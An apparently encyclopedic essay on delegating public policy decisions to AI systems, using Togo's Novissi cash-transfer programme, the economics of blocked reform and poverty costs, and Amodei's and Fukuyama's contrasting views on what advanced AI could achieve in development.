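# Delegating public policy and governance decisions to AI systems: justification and limits

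## What it means to delegate a policy decision to an AI system

Delegating a decision means giving another party the power to make it instead of making it oneself. Governments do this constantly. Parliaments leave the details of food safety to agencies, ministers leave individual benefit claims to caseworkers, and many countries leave interest rates to a central bank. Public bodies have also delegated some decisions to software. Now that AI systems can research, draft and argue about policy, people ask whether these systems could also divide up a budget, choose between policies or write the law, and if so, what limits people should put on them.

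This debate involves a factual question and a question about entitlement. The factual question is whether a society that misses a goal nearly everybody claims to share, such as ending extreme poverty, lacks the knowledge to reach it or is held back by politics and weak institutions. The other question is who is entitled to decide.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. A delegate's mandate consists of the goal, powers and limits it receives.

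### Five degrees of delegation

Novissi, a programme in Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, illustrates the differences. The government launched it in April 2020 to make emergency cash payments to people who had lost income in the COVID-19 lockdowns. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor but had no register of them, and the last census, from 2011, had no data on household wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe the method they built for the government. One machine-learning model had estimated wealth across the country from satellite images, and the researchers averaged its estimates for each of the 397 cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. Another model, trained on a survey of 8,915 mobile-phone subscribers, estimated how poor each subscriber was from records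 of phone use. People registered by phone, and those who qualified received five monthly payments by mobile money, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

The decision here is who receives money, and how much. A government could delegate it to an AI system to five different degrees:

1. The AI informs. Officials get a map of estimated poverty. They choose the recipients and the amounts by whatever reasoning they like, and they may ignore the map.
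2. The AI recommends. It produces a list of names with an amount beside each, and no money moves until an official approves.
3. The AI decides unless a person objects. The payments go out on Friday unless an official stops them. The official may have exactly the same list on the desk as before, but doing nothing now means yes.
4. The AI decides within a mandate. The government fixes the budget, the region and the aim. The system picks the recipients, sets each amount and pays, and no official looks at single cases. People can still audit the results, and change or withdraw the mandate.
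5. The AI sets the goals. It decides what the money is for, including whether cash payments are a good use of it at all.

Togo came closest to delegating a decision within a mandate. The government gave instructions to favour the 100 poorest cantons and, within them, the poorest individuals. The money covered 29% of the people in those cantons, and the model's estimate of each person's wealth determined who qualified. The model and the phone records it uses need to be kept current. Aiken and colleagues found that when either was about 18 months out of date, precision fell by 10–14%, which removed most of the advantage over paying everyone in the poorest places.

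"How much" is the more revealing half of the decision. The researchers worked through it as an exercise, with a budget of US$4 million, 154,238 registrants and equal payments to everyone chosen. Paying all of them comes to about $26 each; paying the poorest 29% comes to about $89 each. To say which is better one needs a rule for adding up people's gains, and they used a standard one from economics, in which the benefit a person gets from consuming an amount *c* is

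*u(c) = c^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)*

When ρ is 1, the formula uses the logarithm of *c* instead. The number ρ sets how much more an extra dollar counts when it goes to somebody poor. At ρ = 0, a dollar counts the same whoever gets it, and as ρ rises, the total depends more and more on the very poorest. Under a mandate, people choose ρ and the system does the arithmetic. If the system sets the goals, it also has to choose ρ, and it can't find the right value in the phone records.

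The choice of goal can greatly affect who benefits from a policy. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) uses a cash programme in Kenya to compare two aims, paying the people who are worst off and paying the people whose lives the money would change most. It finds that choosing recipients by deprivation alone is unattractive under standard welfare criteria unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. An AI system free to set the goal could therefore stop giving priority to the poorest and have a respectable economic argument for doing so. Many voters would still object, without being mistaken about the facts.

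Engineers have graded automation for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a recent scale for AI agents, naming each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. Designers can require a very capable system to ask before every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow task. Progress in AI therefore does not by itself move a government from one degree of delegation to the next; someone has to choose the move or let it happen. The scale does not reach the last degree in the list above, because even the observer's agent is working on its user's request.

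### Three kinds of public decision

The degrees describe how much of a decision the AI takes over, but the kind of decision matters just as much. One kind is applying a rule to a case, such as deciding whether a particular woman is among the poorest 29% in her canton. Another is choosing a policy, such as whether to select people by phone records, place or occupation, and whether to give everyone the same sum. A third is making law or setting goals, such as deciding whether the state owes these people support and who should pay for it. Any degree can go with any kind. An AI might draft a bill that a parliament can reject, or it might cut off a family's payments without any person reviewing the decision.

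A person can consistently accept AI for one of these kinds of decision and reject it for another, partly because some are easier to check than others. Decisions about individual cases can be checked against measurements. In rural Togo, the phone-based model missed 53% of the people who truly belonged to the poorest 29%, a high error rate but lower than the 59% to 78% that the government's other available methods would have missed. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) reviews some further support for the method from a test in Afghanistan, where phone data identified ultra-poor households nearly as well as a survey of their possessions did, and combining the two worked better than either alone. Policies are harder to check because one has to know what would have happened under a different policy, and for goals there is no error rate to measure.

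Mistakes also have different effects. A family that the system wrongly refuses can appeal, if an appeal exists, whereas a badly chosen policy fails everyone under it in the same way. The standard for whether a system is entitled to decide may also change. Eva Erman, a professor of political science, describes a sliding scale in *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, an interview from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. She finds it very hard to see how an AI could legislate with democratic legitimacy. She places policy-making below legislation, followed by administrative decisions, where AI is already used. Her working hypothesis is that each may have its own criteria.

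American administrative law already limits how Congress can delegate decisions to agencies, which both make rules and judge cases. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its action, and must be extremely explicit about what it is delegating on questions of major importance. Caputo suggests similar limits for AI, with some matters that people must settle or at least closely direct.

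These distinctions are easier to define than to maintain, and a government may believe it has delegated only individual cases when it has also delegated a good part of the policy. Togo's phone survey could not measure consumption, so the researchers trained and evaluated the model on a proxy for poverty that captured roughly 48% of the variation in consumption. Another choice was to pay people by mobile phone. An earlier survey had found that only half of individuals in rural areas owned a phone, though many more lived in a household with one. Neither choice looks like a decision about an individual case, but both affected who got money. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) point out in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that automation often brings in outside experts who end up making substantive policy decisions.

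### Nominal and real authority

If the law requires an official to sign every payment, and the official signs whatever an AI system proposes, the system is in effect making the decisions, even though its formal role is only to recommend.

Economists have a vocabulary for this. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide, which they call formal authority and which one may also call nominal, from real authority, the effective control over what happens. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior knows the options, she picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If she does not, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because anything she chose blindly might be worse. That proposal is worth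 αB to her on average, where α measures how far their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect

*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*

Suppose the official properly investigates one case in twenty (*E* = 0.05) and the AI always has a proposal ready (*e* = 1). The AI then has real authority in 95% of cases. If α is 0.9, the official gets about 90% of the best possible result, so signing is sensible. If α is 0.5, she gets a little over half. The two situations may look much the same to her, since she learns the difference only in the few cases she examines.

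Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency, both of which are present in an emergency cash programme. An official who gave each of Togo's 154,238 registrants one minute would need more than a year of full-time work. The model fits software less well in one respect. The main reason in the model for giving subordinates formal authority is that they will work harder to find things out if nobody can overrule them. An AI system probably needs no such encouragement, but whoever gives it formal authority still loses control.

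Courts and regulators have had to consider when an automated output counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculated credit scores that banks used to decide on loans. The European Union's Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision because a poor one led "in almost all cases" to a refusal, Verfassungsblog (2023) reports. British data-protection rules use a similar test. The rules on automated decisions do not apply if a person reviews the decision with real discretion to change it, but merely approving the output does not count, according to *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a note by the law firm Travers Smith. The British regulator, ICO (2026), refers to evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they apply meaningful human involvement.

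An AI system can also hold a formal title without making the decisions that go with it. Albania gave an AI system the post of minister in 2025, but nobody can tell from the title alone who actually makes the decisions.

### What blocks social goals, and who should decide

People arguing about who should hold authority often confuse competence, legitimacy and public acceptance. Competence is the ability to reach a given goal well. Legitimacy is the right to exercise public power. Public acceptance means that people go along with a power or believe it is rightful, and that belief can be wrong. Stone and Mittelstadt distinguish competence from legitimacy with the example of someone who is a far better investor than a friend, and cares about her, but still has no right to run her finances. Philosophers disagree about what confers such a right, and some think good results can.

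How much authority an AI would need to be useful depends partly on whether the obstacle to better policy is analytic or political. If the obstacle is analytic, meaning that nobody knows which policy would work, an AI adviser is usually enough, because it can supply the missing knowledge while the people who decide now go on deciding. Togo is a partial exception, because the government lacked knowledge about a very large number of separate people, and no office could have digested that as advice. If the obstacle is political, the policy is known, but people able to block it would lose by it, or people disagree about whether they want it. Better advice may then change very little, and the case for an AI has to rest on taking a decision away from somebody.

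This is why both camps can use the argument that the obstacles are political. In *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls an engineer at an AI company who thought that advanced AI would soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear for their jobs, businesses do not want their streets dug up, the finance minister has other priorities, and in many places armed gangs buy water cheaply and resell it at extortionate prices. He writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them.

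Someone who favours AI rule can accept all of that and draw the opposite conclusion, that politicians should be removed if they are the obstacle. Even cautious writers offer some support for this argument. Erman allows that an AI might reduce corruption, since it would have no friends to favour, and Caputo thinks AI might make better governance possible than human-run agencies can offer. Neither proposes replacing elected government.

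How much delegation can achieve depends largely on who can block a decision. Of everyone on Fukuyama's list, only the finance minister holds an office that a state could hand to an AI. The residents, shopkeepers and gangs would remain, and the pipes would not be laid unless people carried out the decision. The gangs are criminals, but the residents and the water workers are citizens with something to lose, and a plan that succeeds by denying them a say needs a justification beyond sound engineering. Fukuyama's argument also has a gap. He imagines a machine that produces a plan but has no power, and does not consider one that controls the water ministry's budget, which is the kind that advocates of delegation have in mind.

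## Whether poverty persists for want of knowledge or for political reasons

Fukuyama's water example, published in October 2025, makes the case that poor countries stay poor mainly for political reasons, so more intelligence would change little. Many economists and political scientists would agree. If Fukuyama is right, people who expect AI to speed up development in poor countries, including Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, are largely mistaken.

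Few people would dispute that engineers know how to build a water system, or that those who would lose by one can often stop it. But the argument also assumes that a more intelligent adviser cannot change who loses or who can block the system, which is less certain. Fukuyama writes that these cities lack a plan for putting the system in place, and such a plan consists largely of knowledge: which streets to dig up first, what each district can afford, and what the water workers would accept in return for their jobs. With that knowledge, the city could satisfy some opponents cheaply. For example, it could refund the modest sum a shopkeeper loses when roadworks stop trade for three weeks. But no timetable for the roadworks would win over the gangs, because they are armed and would lose their whole business.

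### Six kinds of obstacle

To tell these cases apart, it helps to ask whether the government would adopt and carry out the best policy if everyone knew what it was. The table applies this test to six obstacles a city might face.

| Obstacle | In the water case | If everyone knew the best policy tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Nobody has worked out where the old pipes leak or what households can pay | The obstacle is gone |
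| Missing money | The city cannot afford the pipes and nobody will lend | It remains, unless the better policy is also much cheaper |
| Losers with the power to block | Workers strike and gangs threaten the building crews | It remains, and the losers now know exactly what they stand to lose |
| Commitment problems | The city promises the workers pensions and they do not believe it | It remains |
| Weak state capability | The utility cannot read its meters, collect its bills or mend its pumps | The government adopts the policy and fails to carry it out |
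| Disagreement about values | The finance minister would rather build hospitals | The test gives no answer, because people disagree about what "best" means |

Among the obstacles to reducing poverty, missing knowledge is the analytic one. Resistance from powerful groups that would lose from reform, commitment problems and disagreement about values are political. Shortages of money and state capability fall somewhere in between, since they can have political causes.

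The test doesn't fully separate lack of knowledge from political causes, because "everyone" includes the voters. Residents who learned how much they overpay the gangs might elect a mayor willing to confront them, so knowledge can change who holds power as well as inform those who already hold it.

### Why rulers block reforms that would make the country richer

It is puzzling that a reform with large benefits should fail because a few people lose by it, since the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In *Nobel Lecture*, Acemoglu (2025) sets out the two-part explanation he developed with the political scientist James Robinson.

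Powerful people may block a change because it would reduce their income and the government has no good way to share the gains with them. For example, a family that owns the only cement company will resist competition, even if cheaper cement would make the country richer. Acemoglu calls such people economic losers. They may also be political losers, meaning the change would weaken their hold on power. In that case, even if there is a way to compensate them, they cannot be sure they will still be powerful enough to collect.

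Suppose a reform would bring citizens gains worth 100. It would cost the ruling elite 30 immediately in lost profits, and another 50 through the loss of power and the later income that power would have brought. The country as a whole would gain 100 − 30 − 50 = 20. In principle, the citizens could pay the elite 80, leaving the elite no worse off and the citizens with a gain of 20.

The citizens do not have 80 today, so they would have to pay it out of the gains, which arrive after the reform. By then the elite has no way to make them pay. The elite foresees this, expects to lose 80 and receive nothing, and blocks the reform, even though nobody lacks information.

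The promise need not be certain for the deal to work, but it has to be quite reliable. If *p* is the probability that the citizens will pay and *C* is the sum they promise, the elite accepts only if

*p·C ≥ 80*

The citizens cannot offer more than the 100 they gain, so the elite will accept only if it puts *p*, the chance of payment, at 0.8 or higher. If it puts *p* at 0.5, no offer the citizens can make is large enough.

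Leaving the elite in power does not solve the problem either. The elite would then lose only 30, which it could recover through taxes. But a ruler strong enough to take 30 from the citizens can also take 100, and people who expect this will not invest, so the gains never appear. Acemoglu treats this as another failure of commitment, this time by the ruler.

Institutions sometimes make such promises believable. Acemoglu cites the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who argue that England's move to parliamentary rule after 1688 committed the government to repaying its loans. He and Robinson similarly argue that elites facing a revolt sometimes extended the vote because a promise to share wealth would not have held once the danger passed, whereas the vote gave the poor lasting power to enforce it.

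The theory also explains why people who would lose from a reform cannot always stop it. English handloom weavers organised against the new textile machines in the early nineteenth century, and the government suppressed them. Anyone assessing a blocked policy therefore has to ask who has the power to stop it, as well as who would lose from it.

Acemoglu and his co-authors compared former colonies and found that places where European settlers had faced high death rates have weaker rule of law and lower incomes today. Acemoglu estimates that differences in institutions can account for perhaps as much as 51% of the variation in income among former colonies, though he cautions that this does not mean history explains 51% of it. The economist David Albouy has disputed the data on settler deaths, which Acemoglu and his co-authors have defended. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns institutions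 in general, so it cannot show that a commitment problem, rather than an empty treasury or a poorly run utility, keeps a particular city without water.

### When the state cannot carry out its own policy

A government that has adopted a policy still has to get thousands of employees to carry it out. In *Building State Capability* (2017), Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock describe one test of this ability. Economists posted ten letters to invented business addresses in each of 159 countries. International postal rules require countries to return such letters. About 60% came back, and some countries returned none. Postal workers know how to return a letter, doing so costs very little, and no lobby profits from lost mail. The experiment is therefore a fairly pure measure of whether an organisation can do what its own rules require.

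Governments can hide a weak administration by copying the outward form of one that works, a practice known as isomorphic mimicry. A country may pass a model law on public purchasing and open an agency to enforce it, yet still award contracts to a minister's relatives. Foreign donors often encourage this because they can check a new law more easily than a change in how officials behave.

Some tasks need much more capability than others. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock ask whether a task involves many transactions, whether staff must use judgement on the spot, whether it provides a service or imposes an obligation, and whether a reliable technique exists. A small team of specialists can set an interest rate. A water utility needs staff to read meters, mend pumps and send out bills every day, and to cut off customers who do not pay. Sending cash to mobile phones involves many transactions but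 little judgement, which helps explain how Togo ran Novissi without a register of the poor.

Weak state capability often has political causes. A party that stays in office by handing out public jobs has little reason to hire on merit. Conflict can also destroy the capability a country already has. Acemoglu describes how the regimes in Syria and Libya responded to the Arab Spring protests with repression, and how the fighting that followed broke down the state. Using force to remove those who block change carries the same risk.

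The three authors advise governments to start from a specific local problem, try a solution, check the result and adjust, instead of importing a finished design. If they are right, some of the knowledge a city needs for its water system does not exist until the staff produce it by running the system.

### What it would cost to end extreme poverty

Giving people cash avoids some of these difficulties. It requires no pipes or trained teachers, and few people have a direct interest in stopping it. This makes it a good case for examining how much of the problem is simply a lack of money.

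*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) estimated the cost of using cash payments to cut extreme poverty to 1% of the population. It defined extreme poverty as living on less than $2.15 a day at 2017 international prices, and put the cost at $170 billion a year for 23 countries. An enlarged 2026 version covers 34 countries, where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live.

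Governments do not know who is poor, because national surveys of household consumption typically reach between 0.001% and 0.01% of the population. The researchers therefore look for a rule that identifies poor households from things an official could check, such as family size, appliances, building materials and district. They leave out traits that are hard to verify, such as income, and sensitive ones, such as ethnicity.

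For each country they take a survey that records both what a family consumes, *Y*, and its visible traits, *X*. An algorithm uses 60% of the households to learn a payment rule *t(X)*, which turns traits into a sum of money. Within a fixed budget, it seeks the rule that minimises

*average of max(0, c − Y − t(X))*

where *c* is the poverty line. This is the average amount by which people still fall short of the line after they have received the money. The researchers then try the rule on the remaining 40% of households and find the budget at which only 1% of people stay poor. They minimise the shortfall rather than the number of poor people because, if the government knew everyone's consumption, the cheapest way to reduce the number would be to pay those just under the line and pass over the poorest.

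The cost for the 34 countries is $211 billion a year, which is 19% of the cost of giving everyone there $2.15 a day. The researchers extrapolate this to $304 billion for the whole world, or 0.28% of world output. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports a similar figure, about $318 billion, for the 2025 version. Raising the line to the World Bank's newer standard of $3.00 a day, at 2021 prices, would increase the cost for the 34 countries by 64%.

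If governments could see exactly what every household consumed, the same reduction in the total shortfall would cost about $52 billion instead of $211 billion. Roughly three-quarters of the cost therefore comes from not knowing who is poor. Better data can save some of that money, though perhaps not much. In Togo, adding satellite images to the survey data cut the cost by 6%.

Most poor countries could not pay the rest themselves. The payments would take 16% of national output, on a simple average across the 34 countries. Rich countries clearly could pay. The worldwide sum is somewhat larger than the foreign aid that OECD members, mostly rich countries, gave in 2023, and about an eighth of what the world spends on alcoholic drinks. Brookings, an American research institute, concludes that the world has chosen not to spend the money.

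The word "chosen" is a little too simple, because no single government decides for the world. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* reproduces a poll from early 2026 in which 73.5% of respondents in nine OECD countries supported giving 0.5% of rich countries' output to poor countries' governments as aid. Yet actual aid has fallen sharply since 2023. Each country may be willing to pay only if it trusts the others to do the same, which would be a commitment problem between governments. Voters may also care less about the matter than they tell pollsters, since agreeing with a pollster does not commit them to anything.

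The researchers make generous assumptions about delivery. Their total covers the payments but not the cost of administering them, which they expect to be modest because existing programmes spend about $1 to $3 to register a household and typically pay fees of no more than 3% of the amount they transfer. But they accept that countries without identity or payment systems may need larger investments first. They also assume that each dollar paid raises a family's consumption by a dollar, that the money does not replace other programmes, and that governments repeat the surveys regularly. Some of what they leave out would make the plan more effective. In one experiment in rural Kenya, village economies grew by about $2.50 for every dollar that came in. Other omissions are more worrying. The survey for Sudan dates from 2009 and the one for Yemen from 2014, and the plan would now require registering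 and paying families in both countries after devastating wars.

### When knowledge was the obstacle

The evidence so far mostly supports Fukuyama, but politics doesn't explain everything. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that giving politicians better information does make a difference.

Researchers ran an experiment at a convention for newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes; 37.9% of those invited came. A presenter explained the findings of earlier trials, including one in Peru where simple letters raised compliance by 10%. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent reminders. In the control group, 32% did, and attending the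 session raised the probability by 10 percentage points.

Some mayors had therefore not adopted a useful policy because they did not know about the evidence for it. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered 764 municipal officials the results of studies on programmes for young children. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn a result. Most changed their estimates afterwards, but about a quarter did not.

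The reminder letters were an easy case, as the researchers acknowledge. They picked a policy that was cheap, simple and not obviously sensitive, and it brought in revenue the mayors wanted. Even so, the figures suggest that well over half of the mayors who attended did not have reminders in place a year or two later. The session may also have worked by making tax collection seem more urgent rather than through the evidence it presented, although it had no effect on another common policy, financial incentives for paying on time. The experiment leaves open whether evidence would persuade a mayor to adopt something expensive, or something a powerful local family opposed.

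Medicine offers larger examples. Cholera kills through dehydration, and until the late 1960s the standard treatment for severe cases was an intravenous drip, which requires sterile fluid and trained staff. Researchers then established that sugar helps the gut absorb salt and water even during cholera, so many patients can recover by drinking a solution of sugar, salt and water. In 1971 the Indian doctor Dilip Mahalanabis ran short of drips in a camp for refugees from the war in what became Bangladesh, and used the solution instead. Under 4% of his patients died, compared with up to 30% earlier in the epidemic. The Bangladeshi charity BRAC later sent workers from house to house to teach mothers to mix a version from salt, molasses and water.

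Oral rehydration spread because it faced few other obstacles once it was discovered. It cost almost nothing, it took nothing from anyone powerful, and a mother could give it at home without waiting for an official. Yet half a century later many children with diarrhoea still do not receive it, so discovering a remedy does not ensure that everyone gets it, even when nobody objects.

New ideas can also help with obstacles that look purely political. Rodrik (2014), in *When Ideas Trump Interests*, argues that theories of blocked reform depend as much on what elites believe they can do as on what they want. A new policy option can therefore change the outcome without a shift in power. In China's price reforms of the 1980s, for example, farmers still delivered a fixed quota of grain at the old official price but could sell anything extra at market prices. The people who depended on cheap grain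 still got it, so they had much less reason to resist.

In the example of the elite and the citizens, a comparable invention would be a way to pay the 80 that does not depend on trust, such as giving the elite shares in the new businesses before it gives up power. That would help only if the elite expected its shares to be safe afterwards. Rodrik still thinks any model of politics that leaves out organised interests is bound to be incomplete. *The Political Economy of Ideas* (Mukand and Rodrik, 2018), a later paper, describes how ideas and vested interests influence each other.

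Political power also affects what a society finds out. Acemoglu and two colleagues found that Chinese academics appear to change their research topics to please the deans and party officials who control funding and promotion. In such cases, an apparent lack of knowledge may itself have a political cause.

### Which obstacles dominate for which goals

Knowledge matters most for goals that people can reach with a cheap technique and little help from the state. Curing a disease is the clearest example. Before the discovery of oral rehydration therapy, political will would not have helped cholera patients who could not get a drip. Afterwards, much of the work was teaching people to use the therapy.

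The main obstacle to providing a minimum income is that the people with the money are in other countries and have not agreed to pay. Better knowledge of who is poor could make it much cheaper, but rich countries can already afford the estimated cost, so they are not held back by a lack of knowledge. In places at war, the state's capability may matter more than either knowledge or willingness to pay.

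Water systems, schools and clinics depend heavily on state capability, because they need many people to do their jobs well for decades. They also leave some local people worse off, and a city can compensate some of them but would have to fight others. Fukuyama is mostly right about these services, though a good plan would reduce the number of people who have to lose out.

Commitment problems and opposition from powerful people who would lose from reform are likely to matter most for sustained economic growth, which often requires ending monopolies and limiting what rulers can take. Growth is also the most important of these goals for reducing poverty. The share of the world's people in extreme poverty fell from an estimated 41% in 1981 to 8% in 2024, largely alongside growth. Pritchett regards the extreme poverty line as a milestone that countries should pass on the way to something much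 better. A country that received the cash payments every year but never reformed its economy would still need them a generation later.

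## Which of these obstacles advanced AI could remove

*Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, a year before Fukuyama's essay, contains Amodei's case for optimism but concedes part of Fukuyama's objection. Amodei imagines millions of copies of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, and asks what would still slow them down. He borrows the economic idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei asks how much greater intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. The limits include the pace of the physical world, missing data, unpredictability, the laws of physics, and people, with their laws, habits and governments.

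In the starkest version of the idea, a result *Y* depends on intelligence *I* and human cooperation *H* like this:

*Y = min(I, H)*

Under the formula, more intelligence adds nothing once *I* is larger than *H*. Amodei thinks the world is less rigid than that, and expects the other inputs to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but intelligence to get around many of them over time. Fukuyama's account of the water system is much closer to the formula.

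Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because people constrain an economy in so many ways. But several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century after planners made a few good decisions, such as favouring exports. He finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could do as well or better. He hopes the spread of new technologies will add another 10%, bringing growth to 20% a year. He calls this his "dream scenario" and thinks it would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years.

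The arithmetic works only if one allows the full ten years. Income in the region is about $2,000 a head, and

*2,000 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 5,000*, while *2,000 × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 12,400*

China's income per head was roughly $13,000 in 2024. If the 20% growth rate refers to the whole economy rather than to income per head, population growth of about 2.5% a year lowers the ten-year figure to about $9,700. Very few countries have grown that fast for several years in a row, and the best-known recent case, Guyana, did it by starting to pump oil.

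How much advanced AI could help depends a good deal on why East Asia succeeded. Amodei treats the region's growth as a sign that intelligence improves economic decisions. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) draws on a different explanation, in which officials in South Korea and Taiwan were hard to bribe or capture but worked closely with private firms, and the trust between them took decades to build. The strategy of export-led growth has long been public, but few governments have managed to follow it, which suggests that intelligence was not what was lacking.

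Amodei says that any plan made by AI would have to deal with corruption and weak institutions. He doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and thinks governments should not hand their economic policy to one that could, but he leaves it unclear what an AI finance minister would be allowed to do. Even a minister that controlled only a few policy tools would hold some power. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it deeply unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

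### Choosing better policies

The simplest route is for an AI system to advise the government. The system reads the evidence on a problem, predicts what each available policy would do in a particular country and recommends one, which the government adopts and carries out. This works only if the system predicts well and the government wants the result.

Recent tests of AI prediction are somewhat encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tests whether language models can predict 3,068 effects from 39 papers, in trials that economists had described in advance. More capable models seemed to do better, but fewer of the results came out after their training data ended, so there are fewer cases where we can be confident that the answer was not in that data. The researchers see considerable scope for using such forecasts to inform policy.

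*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language models could predict the behavior of American households, including their responses to changes in policy. Most models did better than assuming no change, and the best one cut the error on numerical outcomes by 12.2%, but a conventional statistical method that combines many small decision trees did best on most tasks.

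A finance minister may also have to wait several quarters to see what a decision did. Language models can give economic advice that sounds reasonable whether or not it fits how an economy behaves. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, therefore let a model set policy in six simulated economies and judged its choices by their consequences. This is a sensible test to require before any ministry relies on a language model, though simulated economies don't include unions or gangs.

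Better rules for choosing recipients and setting payments can save a great deal of money. The plan in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* costs $211 billion a year. It would cost about $95 billion (45%) more if governments chose recipients only by where they live, and 39% more if every recipient in a country got the same sum. More advanced software may add little to these savings, because more flexible machine-learning methods often improve the choice of recipients only modestly, according to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025). With 10% less survey data to learn from, the plan's cost rises by 1%, or about $2 billion a year. Surveys cost far less than the payments, so collecting more data could be worth more than improving the model.

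This route removes the analytic obstacle. It works for policies that no one powerful objects to, like the Brazilian mayors' tax reminders, and it can help identify which of several reforms would hurt the fewest people. It doesn't help when a finance minister has read the recommendation but prefers to please somebody else.

### Going round weak institutions

Togo's Novissi programme is the best-documented case of a government using machine learning in place of an institution it lacked. It began around the capital, Lomé, where the government used a voter roll to identify informal workers and paid them. People enrolled by dialling a code on any mobile phone. Women received about $22.50 a month and men about $20, for three months, and roughly 510,000 people got money without meeting an official. For the rural phase, the government selected recipients with a machine-learning model that used phone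 data, instead of by occupation.

Aiken and colleagues compared how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss, in both the rural programme and a hypothetical national one.

| Way of choosing recipients | Missed in the rural programme | Missed in a national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| The poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (large districts) | 61% | 55% |
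| Everyone in the poorest cantons (small districts) | 67% | 52% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal occupations, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| A full household register with a freshly calibrated poverty test | No data | 37% |

The phone method did best in the rural programme, where people's circumstances were more alike and their place or occupation revealed less about who was poorest. Across the whole country, simply paying farm workers would have done slightly better than the phone method. A full register would have done better than both, at least while its data were recent, but Togo did not have one.

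Poor people missed out mainly because they did not complete registration, rather than because of the model's mistakes. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, 72% of those who tried succeeded, and the model then identified 47% of the poorest. If these rates are independent, which is only roughly true, then out of 100 eligible poor people, 40 tried, 29 registered and about 14 were chosen. A perfect model would have chosen all 29, but the other 71 would still have missed out. Some had no phone or had never heard of the programme, and others could not complete the registration, which took four attempts on average. Only 33% of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71% of rural men, although several people could register through one handset. The model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men.

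The AI in Novissi replaced one missing institution, but it also depended on several that already worked. Togo had a voter roll that covered roughly 87% of adults, a statistical office able to survey thousands of people during a pandemic, two phone companies willing to share their records, and a mobile-money network.

Evaluators elsewhere report the same dependence. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on assessments of AI systems in poorer countries, calls institutions a harder constraint than technology. A landslide warning is useful only if the state can get it to the village and rescue people afterwards. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India. It struggled because supervisors lacked the capacity to do what it required of them.

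Some technologies need so few people to deliver them that a weak state matters less. Amodei's examples are a single-dose malaria vaccine and the release of mosquitoes that cannot carry the disease. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of its arrival. Such technologies seem the most promising way around weak institutions, much as oral rehydration was, but this approach will not work for services that need many people to run them, such as schools.

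### Changing the politics

A more ambitious hope is that AI could change who wins political fights. The political economist Andrew Hall makes this case in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions understand what is going on, weigh trade-offs and contest power. Under his proposal, voters and governments would be better informed, each citizen would have an AI delegate acting for them, and rules would stop the companies that own the AI from controlling the system.

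The delegate's first job would be monitoring. Few people have time to follow what their city council does, so councillors can do favours for special interests without much risk. An AI delegate could read the record of every meeting, tell a shopkeeper which decision affects her street, and file her objection. If enough people did this, politicians who blocked useful reforms would start to lose votes. Hall cites US research that found that where newspapers covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and legislators worked harder. But this depends on elections that can remove politicians from office. Citizens whose ruler faces no elections would know more about what he was doing but have no better way to stop him.

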